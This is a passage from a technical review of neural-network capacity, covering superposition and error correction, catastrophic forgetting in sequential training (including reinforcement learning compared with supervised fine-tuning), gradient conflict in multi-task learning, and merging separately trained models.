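2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4).

This is 0 for any x up to 1/4 and 1 for any x from 3/4 upwards.

The network has more features than neurons, so it can't use a separate neuron to round each feature. In Adler and Shavit's construction, each neuron's activation would be a whole number without interference, so the network can round each neuron instead. This removes the errors completely and allows any number of layers. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with error-correction layers that reduce the interference before the next step. For a fixed number of active features, their network needs a width of order n^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, to carry out a computation with n features per step correctly on almost all inputs. For a million features,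 n^(2/3) is 10,000.

Rounding works only while the errors stay small. For the 40 published sets of feature directions described earlier, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before thresholds must fail. Once 13 to 45 features were active, depending on the set, at least one feature had no threshold on a linear readout that could identify it in every case. Random directions reached this point with 4 to 40 more active features. These are worst cases, so a threshold may still work on most ordinary inputs.

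If language models use this kind of error correction, they should be less sensitive to a push in an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activations in an early layer of six language models and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. They then compared a push along one concept's direction, such as wealth or gender, with a push split between two concepts. They modeled the response as depending on |a|^p + |b|^p, where a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions. If p is 2, splitting the push does not change the response.

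The measured p was about 2.3 for concepts and about 2 for random directions, in line with the theory. This difference is small. At a p of 2.3, a push split evenly between two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a push along one direction to have the same effect. Such correction would remove little of the interference from a strong steering vector.

### What a trillion parameters allow

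Ignoring constants, a network with 10¹² parameters could compute at most roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ freely chosen ANDs if each parameter stores one usable bit, because m log₂ m is about 10¹² when m is 3 × 10¹⁰. With 16 bits per parameter, the limit would be about 4 × 10¹¹. Adler and Shavit's construction needs more parameters than the lower bound, so 10¹² parameters would be enough for only about 10⁹ ANDs, again ignoring constants and with at most two features active.

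These figures are a rough guide to scale, since the theorems don't provide the constants. The number of conditional behaviors would also be much smaller than the number of ANDs, because recognizing a clinician from their writing probably takes many steps, and a language model also needs its weights for grammar, facts and everything else it does. Developers are unlikely to write billions of rules, but the count also includes every condition the model already computes and should keep.

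### Changing one condition and keeping the rest

The counting bound concerns which combinations of behaviors a network can have, not how easily a developer can move from one combination to another. Suppose an architecture can compute every list of m ANDs. Then for any list it computes now, some other setting of its weights computes the same list with one entry changed, so an exact change without side effects exists. However, every weight could be different in the new setting, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

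In Adler and Shavit's simplest construction, where each feature appears in at most one AND, changing one behavior alters few weights. To replace "clinician and dosage" with "pharmacist and dosage", a developer would send the pharmacist feature into the channel in place of the clinician feature. If every feature and every channel uses 20 of 4,096 neurons, this changes at most 800 of the almost 17 million weights in one matrix. Other channels receive slightly different interference, which the rounding removes. This is an inference from the construction, since Adler and Shavit don't discuss editing. It shows that behaviors can share many neurons and weights and still be adjusted separately by someone who knows the layout.

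Other changes affect many behaviors however wide the network is, because of intrinsic overlap. If a developer changes how the network recognizes clinicians, every behavior that depends on recognizing them changes too. To change only the dosage behavior, the developer has to leave the shared feature alone and edit the step that combines it with the topic.

Above the limit, the architecture can't compute every list, so some combinations of changes are impossible. But a developer usually wants just one new combination, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that one is possible.

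### Whether training finds such networks

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers have disagreed about the best-known small example. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active features. Its error was smaller than that of a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

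Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The way the network embedded its inputs meant that each output effectively had to match the ReLU of its own feature plus a small mixture of the other features. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixture, and a network trained with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. The network had therefore gained by fitting the mixture, so the result was not good evidence that it computed 100 ReLUs.

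The later paper *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the mixture and trains the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of the usual squared error. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one output and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so minimizing them favors dropping one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so minimizing them favors spreading the error across both.

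As expected, the network trained with squared error learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and a network that computes only 50 had 28 times its error. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every case. A hand-designed network with the same kind of code had only 12% more error than the trained one.

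This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. It doesn't contradict Bhagat and colleagues' conclusion, which is about the original network. The trained solution is less exact than the theoretical ones. It makes all its outputs too small, which reduces the interference between features.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast in 400 small networks. At a width of 400, a threshold could identify every tested feature in networks trained with the fourth power of the error, with up to ten features active. Networks trained with squared error always had at least one feature that no threshold could identify, even when it was active alone. Developers train language models with neither penalty, so these results don't show whether the same contrast occurs in them.

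Training can also produce other arrangements. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that was trained to compute the AND of every pair and developed dense circuits instead of the sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found their channels in small networks after ordinary training on a list of ANDs. For now, a developer can't assume that each condition in a trained network will be easy to find and edit.

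A condition can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide, untrained layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A neuron responds more strongly to two features together if they push it in the same direction than if they push it in opposite directions. An observer can therefore read the AND of two features, with an error of order 1/√d, by adding up the neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracting the others. A probe that detects "clinician and dosage" in a language model may likewise have found a by-product that the model never uses, in which case editing that direction would not change the behavior.

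## Learning tasks one after another

Developers usually train a model in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions and then on mathematics, and every stage changes the same weights. If a later stage leaves out the earlier examples, the model's performance on them can collapse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This loss can happen because the network has no room left and must lose something to learn anything new, or because of the training method. In most of the experiments that can separate these causes, the network had room for both the old tasks and the new one, and the training method caused the loss.

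### The first demonstrations

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. French (1999) recounts one of their experiments in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, such as 1 + 5 and 8 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network got only 20% of the old sums right. It got 1% right after ten rounds and none after 15. People who learn a new list of word pairs forget the old list much more gradually.

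McCloskey and Cohen blamed forgetting on the shared weights that also allow a network to generalize. Another researcher argued in 1990 that the learning rule was at fault, and French blamed overlap between the network's internal representations. He made fewer neurons respond strongly to each pattern, which reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns. Such sparse representations also made networks worse at generalizing. In other experiments, a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of the information must have survived.

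### Two examples in a plane

The smallest case is a model with two weights that learns one example and then another. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyze it in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* The model's prediction for an input x is the inner product w · x, where w is the list of weights. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. The model has enough capacity to fit both examples, because some weight vector of length 1 gives the right answer to both.

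Training on an example moves the weights along that example's input until the prediction is right. Each input is therefore both the read and write vector for its task.

The worst case is easy to work out. Let the first input be (1, 0) and the shared solution (0, 1). The right answer to the first example is 0, which the model already gives if its weights start at zero. The second input is (cos θ, sin θ), and its right answer is sin θ. Training on it moves the weights a distance of sin θ along that input. The prediction for the first example is now sin θ cos θ instead of 0, so its squared error is

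sin²θ cos²θ.

| Angle between the inputs | Squared error on the first example |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 15° | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.06 |
| 90° | 0 |

Learning a second example does the most harm to the first when the two are partly similar. The factor sin θ is the distance the weights have to move, and cos θ is the fraction of that movement that affects the first example. Nearly identical examples leave little to correct, while perpendicular examples need a large correction that doesn't affect the first example.

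At 45 degrees the weights end up at (0.5, 0.5), although (0, 1) would have fitted both examples perfectly, so the error comes from the update procedure, not a lack of capacity. Alternating between the two examples gradually removes it. The largest possible error on the first example falls from 0.25 after one round to 0.06 after two and 0.016 after three. Very similar examples start with a smaller error, but it shrinks more slowly. At 10 degrees, it is 0.029 after one round and still 0.017 after ten.

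### Longer sequences

Evron and colleagues extend this analysis to any number of tasks, each with several examples. They assume that a single weight vector of length 1 or less solves every task. Training on a task until it is solved moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. The principal angles between two tasks describe how the spaces spanned by their inputs are tilted relative to each other. Evron and colleagues prove that, with two tasks, the model avoids forgetting for every possible set of right answers only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

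In this model, learning a task never moves the weights further from the shared solution, yet almost complete forgetting is possible. Suppose the two-weight model learns the example (1, 0) and then 90 more, each turned one degree further than the last. Each step adds little to the squared error on the first example, but by the end that error can reach 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. If the model had learned the last example, at 90 degrees, directly after the first, it would have forgotten nothing. Evron and colleagues prove that the average error over all the tasks in a sequence can also come arbitrarily close to 1.

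Repeating tasks helps here too. If T tasks recur in a fixed cycle, the average error after k stages of training is at most T²/√k once k exceeds T². If they recur in random order, the expected error is at most 9d/k for any number of tasks, where d is the number of weights.

### When extra dimensions help

Evron and colleagues analyze forgetting only in models with enough room. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) also vary the amount of room. Their second task has the same answers as the first, but its inputs are rotated within a randomly chosen part of the space. The larger that part, the less similar the tasks. The table gives the worst-case forgetting from their formula, averaged over random rotations and ignoring a small correction for models with few dimensions.

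| Share of dimensions the first task uses | 10% of space rotated | 50% rotated | 100% rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

When the network has few dimensions, forgetting is worst for the least similar tasks. Extra dimensions remove almost all of this forgetting, as they would if it came from packing overlap. For partly similar tasks, forgetting levels off at about 0.06 and extra dimensions no longer help, so these tasks have the worst forgetting when the network has many dimensions.

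Even the forgetting that remains at any width is avoidable. If the first task uses at most half of the dimensions, some set of weights almost certainly solves both tasks, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

### Reserving directions for old tasks

Projection, which can protect capabilities during safety training, can also prevent this forgetting. After each task, the method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) stores the main directions of that task's activations and keeps all later updates perpendicular to every stored direction. In the two-weight example, this rule would allow movement only along (0, 1), which leads straight to the shared solution.

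A layer eventually runs out of room for new tasks. Suppose its inputs have d dimensions and those of task t span rₜ of them. Protecting T tasks reserves the combined span of their inputs, which has at most r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T dimensions. If the tasks' directions are all independent, it has exactly that many, so the sum can't exceed d. For example, if d is 4,096 and each task takes up 200 independent dimensions, 20 tasks fit and 96 dimensions remain.

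Shared directions save room because the method reserves them only once. Two tasks that share s dimensions reserve r₁ + r₂ − s in total. If all the tasks in the example shared 150 of their 200 dimensions, each new task would add only 50, and 78 tasks would fit instead of 20. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) describes a method that instead gives every task its own perpendicular subspace of r dimensions in advance, so a layer of width d has room for d/r tasks, however similar they are.

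The projection that prevents forgetting also stops a new task from changing how the layer responds along directions it shares with old tasks. *TRGP* (2022) points out that when the new task's inputs lie entirely within the space reserved for old ones, the projected update is zero and the network learns nothing from the new task. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) also notes that projection methods work poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

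Protecting gradients instead of inputs uses up the available dimensions much more slowly, because each protected gradient takes only one of a weight matrix's millions of dimensions. But this protection holds only to first order, so *Gradient Projection Memory*, which protects inputs, can use higher learning rates.

### Measuring overlap and forgetting

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in superposition are easier to forget. They used artificial data in which every feature was known. A fixed random network turned each combination of active features into a signal, and a fixed rule gave it a label. They then trained another network to compress the signal into fewer dimensions than a single task had features, then predict the label. Fifty features shared nine dimensions in one version and five in another. The network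 learned the tasks one after another, each with its own features, and the training always included some stored examples from earlier tasks.

To find a feature's direction, the researchers activated that feature alone and recorded the resulting activation vector, wᵢ. They call its length, R, the strength of the feature. If vᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the overlap of feature i with the others is

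Sᵢ = Σ (wⱼ · vᵢ)², summed over all other features j.

Perpendicular features have an overlap of 0, and each of the three arrows in the triangle example has an overlap of 1/2. The researchers counted a drop in a feature's strength as forgetting. They then fitted an equation that predicts the change in a feature's strength from its current strength, its overlap and the time since the network first encountered it.

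Features overlapped more when fewer were active at once. Overlap also tended to grow during training, with a brief dip at the start of each new task. But more overlap didn't always mean more forgetting. Features that were both weak and highly overlapped lost the most strength, especially soon after they first appeared. Strong features were fairly stable even when they overlapped a lot.

Packing therefore seems to make a feature vulnerable, but it doesn't determine whether the network forgets it. The evidence is limited, because a feature can lose strength without making the network's answers worse. The exact equation also varied between runs, although the main pattern stayed the same. No two tasks shared a feature, so the experiment didn't test the partly similar tasks that are most harmful in the linear models.

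### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Large language models allow a more direct test of the training method because developers can teach the same model the same task in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

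Reinforcement learning usually causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training each model on one task and then measuring its average loss of accuracy on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. The training answers for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means an improvement.

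| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
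| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the models' instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, so part of the difference on that task could come from how much they learned. On arithmetic, though, both models learned more than twice as much from reinforcement learning, and their other abilities did not decline. Both therefore had the capacity to learn more arithmetic than they did from supervised fine-tuning without losing those abilities.

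Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same contrast in *RL's Razor* among models that did equally well on the new task. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. This distance, measured as KL divergence, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

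They investigated why in a small network that had learned to label images of clothing and digits. They continued training it on digits alone, accepting any even digit as the label for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different answers were equally correct. Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 a 60% chance of being "4", a 20% chance of being "2" and a 20% chance of being odd. The nearest correct answer is 75% "4" and 25% "2". Always answering "0" would also be correct, but would require a much larger change.

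Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it only reinforces answers the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network toward whichever correct answers the examples contain. When the researchers chose the labels closest to the network's existing outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this small network, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

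Chen and colleagues agree that the key is training on the model's own current answers, but they report that KL divergence and forgetting weren't always linked in their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or better.

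The advantage of reinforcement learning has limits. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on a long series of tasks. Two reinforcement learning methods caused little forgetting for most of the series but a lot in its later stages. A third caused substantial forgetting overall.

### Replay as a test for lack of room

Replay mixes old examples, or similar ones, into the new training. If a model trained this way keeps its old abilities and still learns the new task, it had room for both. Joint training, in which a model learns all the tasks at the same time, is a similar test.

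Most of these tests suggest that a lack of room does not explain the forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the original model generate text, then penalized the model for changing its output probabilities on that text while it learned something new. When they taught Llama 3.2 1B a hardware design language, this method almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. In a simpler experiment, a model with two million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training erased the earlier skills, but replaying examples the model had generated itself preserved all of them.

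Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* that reinforcement learning on one task after another worked about as well as training on all the tasks together. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of sequence caused catastrophic forgetting.

Replay can even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made the new training data up to 2.06 times as effective. If the old and new abilities had been competing for capacity, replay should have made the new task harder to learn.

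A small change to the training algorithm can also prevent much of the forgetting without any old data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting to the output weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. The usual algorithm, Adam, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even weights with tiny gradients can change a lot. Increasing a constant in the divisor, for the output weights only, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings tested, without making the models worse at the new task; training was unstable in the eighth.

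Marek and colleagues found that very small models can run out of capacity when trained for a very long time. They trained a model with six million weights on English and then taught it Spanish. After 20 tokens of English per weight, it could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with replay. Models of the same size that learned both languages together from the start couldn't do well at both either, so a better way of adding Spanish would not have helped.

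Language models can store an estimated two to four bits per weight, or at most three megabytes for this model. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that initially predicted text equally well, although replay made more difference than size.

It isn't clear how close the models in use today are to this limit. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so a few may be near it. But most of the models Marek and colleagues studied had fewer than 50 million weights and learned only one new task. The researchers also inferred how full a model was from its size and performance, rather than measuring the stored information directly.

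## Training tasks together and merging separately trained models

Training a network on several tasks at once avoids most of the forgetting that sequential training causes, because every update takes all the tasks into account. But the tasks still share weights and can require conflicting changes to them. The size of a jointly trained network measurably affects how well it handles many tasks. Developers can also train a separate copy of a model on each task and then merge the copies by combining their weights. Merged models often lose accuracy with only a handful of tasks, and much of that loss comes from the method used to combine the weights.

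### When a step helps one task and hurts another

A task's loss measures the model's errors on that task, and training lowers it by moving the weights against its gradient. Suppose two tasks share two weights and have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is −0.6. To first order, changing the weights by −0.1g₁ lowers the first loss by 0.1 but raises the second by 0.06. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative.

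Two tasks with conflicting gradients can still improve together. In the example, a step of −0.1(g₁ + g₂) lowers both losses by 0.04 to first order. But if g₂ is tripled to (−1.8, 2.4), the same rule lowers the second loss by 0.72 and raises the first by 0.08. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients harm training when one is much longer than the other and the loss is also strongly curved. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the dominant task's loss fall less, and the other task's loss rise more, than the first-order estimate predicts.

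Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way. With the longer g₂, the two gradients become (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 2.4). The step then lowers the first loss by 0.064 and the second by 0.576, so both tasks improve. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are, which lets related tasks continue to help each other.

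### Projection compared with plain weighting

The PCGrad step in this example equals 2.8g₁ + 1.2g₂. For any two conflicting gradients, the PCGrad step is a weighted sum of the two with positive weights. PCGrad can change these weights at every step, so it could do better than training with fixed ones. Yu and colleagues reported improvements of more than 30 percentage points on some reinforcement learning problems.

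Later comparisons found no such advantage. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which gave a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. They then trained models with PCGrad and four other specialized methods. The results of all five methods fell on the same curve. In most runs, the weights the methods implicitly gave each task hardly changed during training.

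Xin and colleagues attribute some of the earlier gains to poorly tuned comparisons. Switching among only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues likewise found that simply adding up the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat the specialized methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022).

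Making the model larger improved the trade-off between French and Chinese, but removing the conflict between their gradients did not, which suggests that this conflict wasn't the main obstacle. Xin and colleagues added layers to a model with 120 million weights to make versions with 142, 165 and 187 million, and the larger models did better at any balance between the languages. The largest model also trained slightly faster than the smallest one did with a method that needs a separate gradient for each task. But a larger model usually translates better even if it learns only one language, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the languages had been competing for room in the model.

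### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

A better test compares each multilingual model with a model of the same size that learns only one language. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) describes such a test for languages with plenty of training text. In the smallest models, adding a billion tokens of other languages did as much harm as removing 88% of the target language's own text. In the largest models tested, it did as much harm as removing 63%. The harm was smaller in larger models, as one would expect if the languages were competing for capacity. However, adding similar languages did slightly more harm than adding dissimilar ones. Similar languages should be able to share more features, so limited capacity may not be the only cause.

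*ATLAS* (2025) estimates how this penalty grows with the number of languages. In its fitted formula, the part of the loss that depends on model size grows as the number of languages to the power of 0.11, so quadrupling the languages would raise that part by about 16%. Training on the languages together also helps a little, and each needs about 32% less text after the quadrupling. Larger models and more training text both reduce the penalty.

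*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests a fixed-size model on rewriting informal spellings in standard form. The model's performance fell by about 40% as the number of languages rose to 12, even though each language added training text. When the total amount of text was held fixed, performance fell by 52%. The experiment can't show whether these drops came from too few weights, interference between the languages, or both.

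The effect can disappear in a larger model. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model with three billion weights did not get worse at English when the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. This contrast is consistent with the earlier finding that very small models can run out of capacity during long training.

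The number of dimensions is unlikely to be the bottleneck. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the representation space has to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Like Garg and colleagues' similar result for features, this result doesn't count the weights a model needs to store each language's vocabulary and grammar.

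### Task vectors

To merge models, a developer starts with one trained model, whose weights are θ₀, and fine-tunes a separate copy for each task. Researchers call the copies experts. If the expert for task t has the weights θₜ, its task vector is

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀.

Task arithmetic gives the merged model the weights θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …, where each coefficient α scales one task vector.

Task vectors are write vectors in the space of weights, so to first order the control matrix has entries gᵢ · τₜ, where gᵢ is the gradient of behavior i and τₜ is the task vector for task t. If each task vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradients of the other tasks' behaviors, a developer can set several behaviors at once by adding the vectors. But fine-tuning can move the weights too far for this approximation to hold.

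Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define a condition that doesn't depend on this formula. They call a model weight disentangled if each task vector changes its output only on that task's own inputs. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x with weights θ, then for every choice of coefficients,

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x belongs to task i,

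f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks.

This condition rules out side effects between tasks, as an identity control matrix does. It is stricter because it also applies to large changes and requires outputs to stay the same on every input outside the tasks, not just for a list of chosen behaviors. However, it allows a task's output to respond to its own vector in any way, not just in proportion to the coefficient.

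Weight disentanglement can't describe two behaviors that should change on the same input. Suppose one task vector makes answers shorter, another makes them more polite, and both should affect the answer to every question. Weight disentanglement would require the output with both vectors to be the same as with either one alone, which is possible only if neither vector has any effect. A control matrix can describe this case.

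Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP, a model that matches images with text, departs from the condition. It departed very little near the original weights, which helps explain why task arithmetic works best after brief fine-tuning with low learning rates and why the best coefficients are usually below 1. They also tested a version of CLIP that keeps only the first-order response to weight changes. This version was better disentangled and kept more of each expert's accuracy after merging, but its experts were so much less accurate before merging that the merged model was still less accurate overall.

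Training expert models for longer can make the model merged from them worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares image experts after 256 and 2,048 training steps. The longer training raised the experts' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but lowered the merged model's accuracy by about three points with three common merging methods. For language tasks, the experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9%, while every merged model lost at least 2.4 points.

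### How performance changes with the number of models

Merged models usually keep less of each expert's skill as the number of experts grows. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports scores for merging 8, 14 and 20 image-recognition experts. On the first eight tasks, the smaller of the two models in the table below scored 48.3% before fine-tuning, and its experts averaged 92.8%. Adding their task vectors gave a merged model that scored 71.1%, so it kept about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The table shows this share for two merging methods. One of them, TSV, keeps only the most important directions of each task vector and makes them perpendicular to those of the other tasks.

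| Experts merged | Smaller model, adding vectors | Smaller model, TSV | Larger model, adding vectors | Larger model, TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 84% | 65% | 91% |
| 14 | 24% | 68% | 43% | 80% |
| 20 | 18% | 59% | 37% | 76% |

The larger model kept more of the improvement in every case, as expected if packing caused part of the loss. Its layers are 1,024 wide instead of 768, but it also has twice as many layers and divides images into smaller patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate width. The sets of 14 and 20 also include different tasks, some of which may be harder to merge. *DivMerge* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging over every combination of two to seven tasks, and it also shows that performance generally falls as the number of tasks rises, whatever the merging method.

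Some decline would occur even if the task vectors didn't overlap. If a developer averages nine perpendicular task vectors, each one acts at a ninth of its strength. Adding them at full strength avoids this, but makes the combined change three times as long as a single task vector, which takes the model further from the region where the vectors act independently. Weakening a vector should matter least for tasks that the original model can already do, and *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that such tasks generally lose less accuracy in a merge.

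Larger language models aren't consistently easier to merge. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight experts for standard language tests. When they averaged the experts' weights, Qwen2.5 lost 13.7% of the experts' accuracy at 3 billion parameters, 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. In the older T5 models, the loss fell from 29.0% in the smallest to 20.0% in the largest.

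Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict these results. They tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the average loss *fell* as they merged more experts, following the formula

average loss = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of experts and L∞, A and b are fitted numbers. Both L∞ and A tend to be lower for larger models. With nine experts, the loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion. But Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged the loss over nine subject areas, so a merge of two experts also had to answer questions in seven areas that neither had studied. Adding the missing experts can improve this average even if each expert's own subject suffers.

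### Proposed limits on merging

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, derive a maximum number of experts. They treat the experts' weight changes as random numbers with variance σ² and assume that every pair of experts has the same correlation, ρ. The average of n experts then has the variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which approaches σ²ρ as n grows. They stop adding experts when the variance comes within a chosen distance Δ of that limit, which gives

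n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ.

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the maximum is eight experts. If Δ is 0.01, it is 80, so the result depends mostly on a threshold the developer chooses. Wang, Xu and colleagues also describe Δ as the minimum amount by which each new expert must reduce the variance, but under that rule the maximum in the first example would be three, not eight. The formula describes the spread of the weights and doesn't include the network's width or behavior.

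In these experiments, performance leveled off at about four to six merged experts (separately trained models). With one merging method, a 2-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8% with two experts to 15.8% with four, and was 15.4% with ten. Its score on common-sense questions peaked at 71.1% with six experts and was 69.9% with ten. These small declines don't establish a hard maximum number of experts.

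Cao and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, based on how much the experts' activations differ. They run the same inputs through two experts and measure the average squared distance, Δ², between their activations in one layer. The merged model can get no closer to both experts than halfway between them, where its average squared distance from each is Δ²/4. With more than two experts, the pair furthest apart sets this minimum.

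But a merged model doesn't need to resemble every expert on every input. Suppose two tasks each account for half of the inputs, and the two experts differ from the original model by equal amounts, each only on its own half. A merged model that matches the right expert on every input would keep both skills perfectly. Its squared distance from each expert, averaged over all inputs, would be Δ²/2, or twice the minimum. The theorem therefore limits how closely a merged model can imitate all its experts at once, but not how many skills it can have.

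### The merging rule, overlap and related tasks

The merging rule causes a large part of the decline. In the table above, both methods merge the same experts into a network of the same size, but with 20 experts, TSV keeps two to three times as much of the improvement as the other method. *HR-Merge* (2026) shows that developers can also recover accuracy after a merge. One merge of six language experts kept at least 92% of the experts' accuracy on five tasks but only 83.6% on the sixth. Restoring some of what the merge had dropped from the task vectors raised the sixth to 90.0% and the average from 93.3% to 94.3%. The network could therefore hold more of the experts' skills than the first merge kept.

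Merging can fail even with two experts. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics model and a programming model with 7 billion weights each. Each model solved more than 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved only 22%. The researchers then averaged the task vectors as before, set the small entries of the average to zero and shrank the rest, which raised the score to 81.4%. The repair worked less well for the experts' more specialized skills. On harder mathematics problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 5.8% before the repair and 53.6% for the mathematics expert.

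Overlap between updates also matters, although simple measures often miss it. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues increased the cosine between task vectors while keeping each expert equally good on its own, and the merged model collapsed. Yet Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation between merging losses and the cosine or three other measures of conflict between the weights. One possible reason is that a weight change affects a task only along directions that the task's inputs use. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore measures whether task vectors are perpendicular after weighting each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. Two vectors can have a large cosine but little overlap by this measure, or the reverse.

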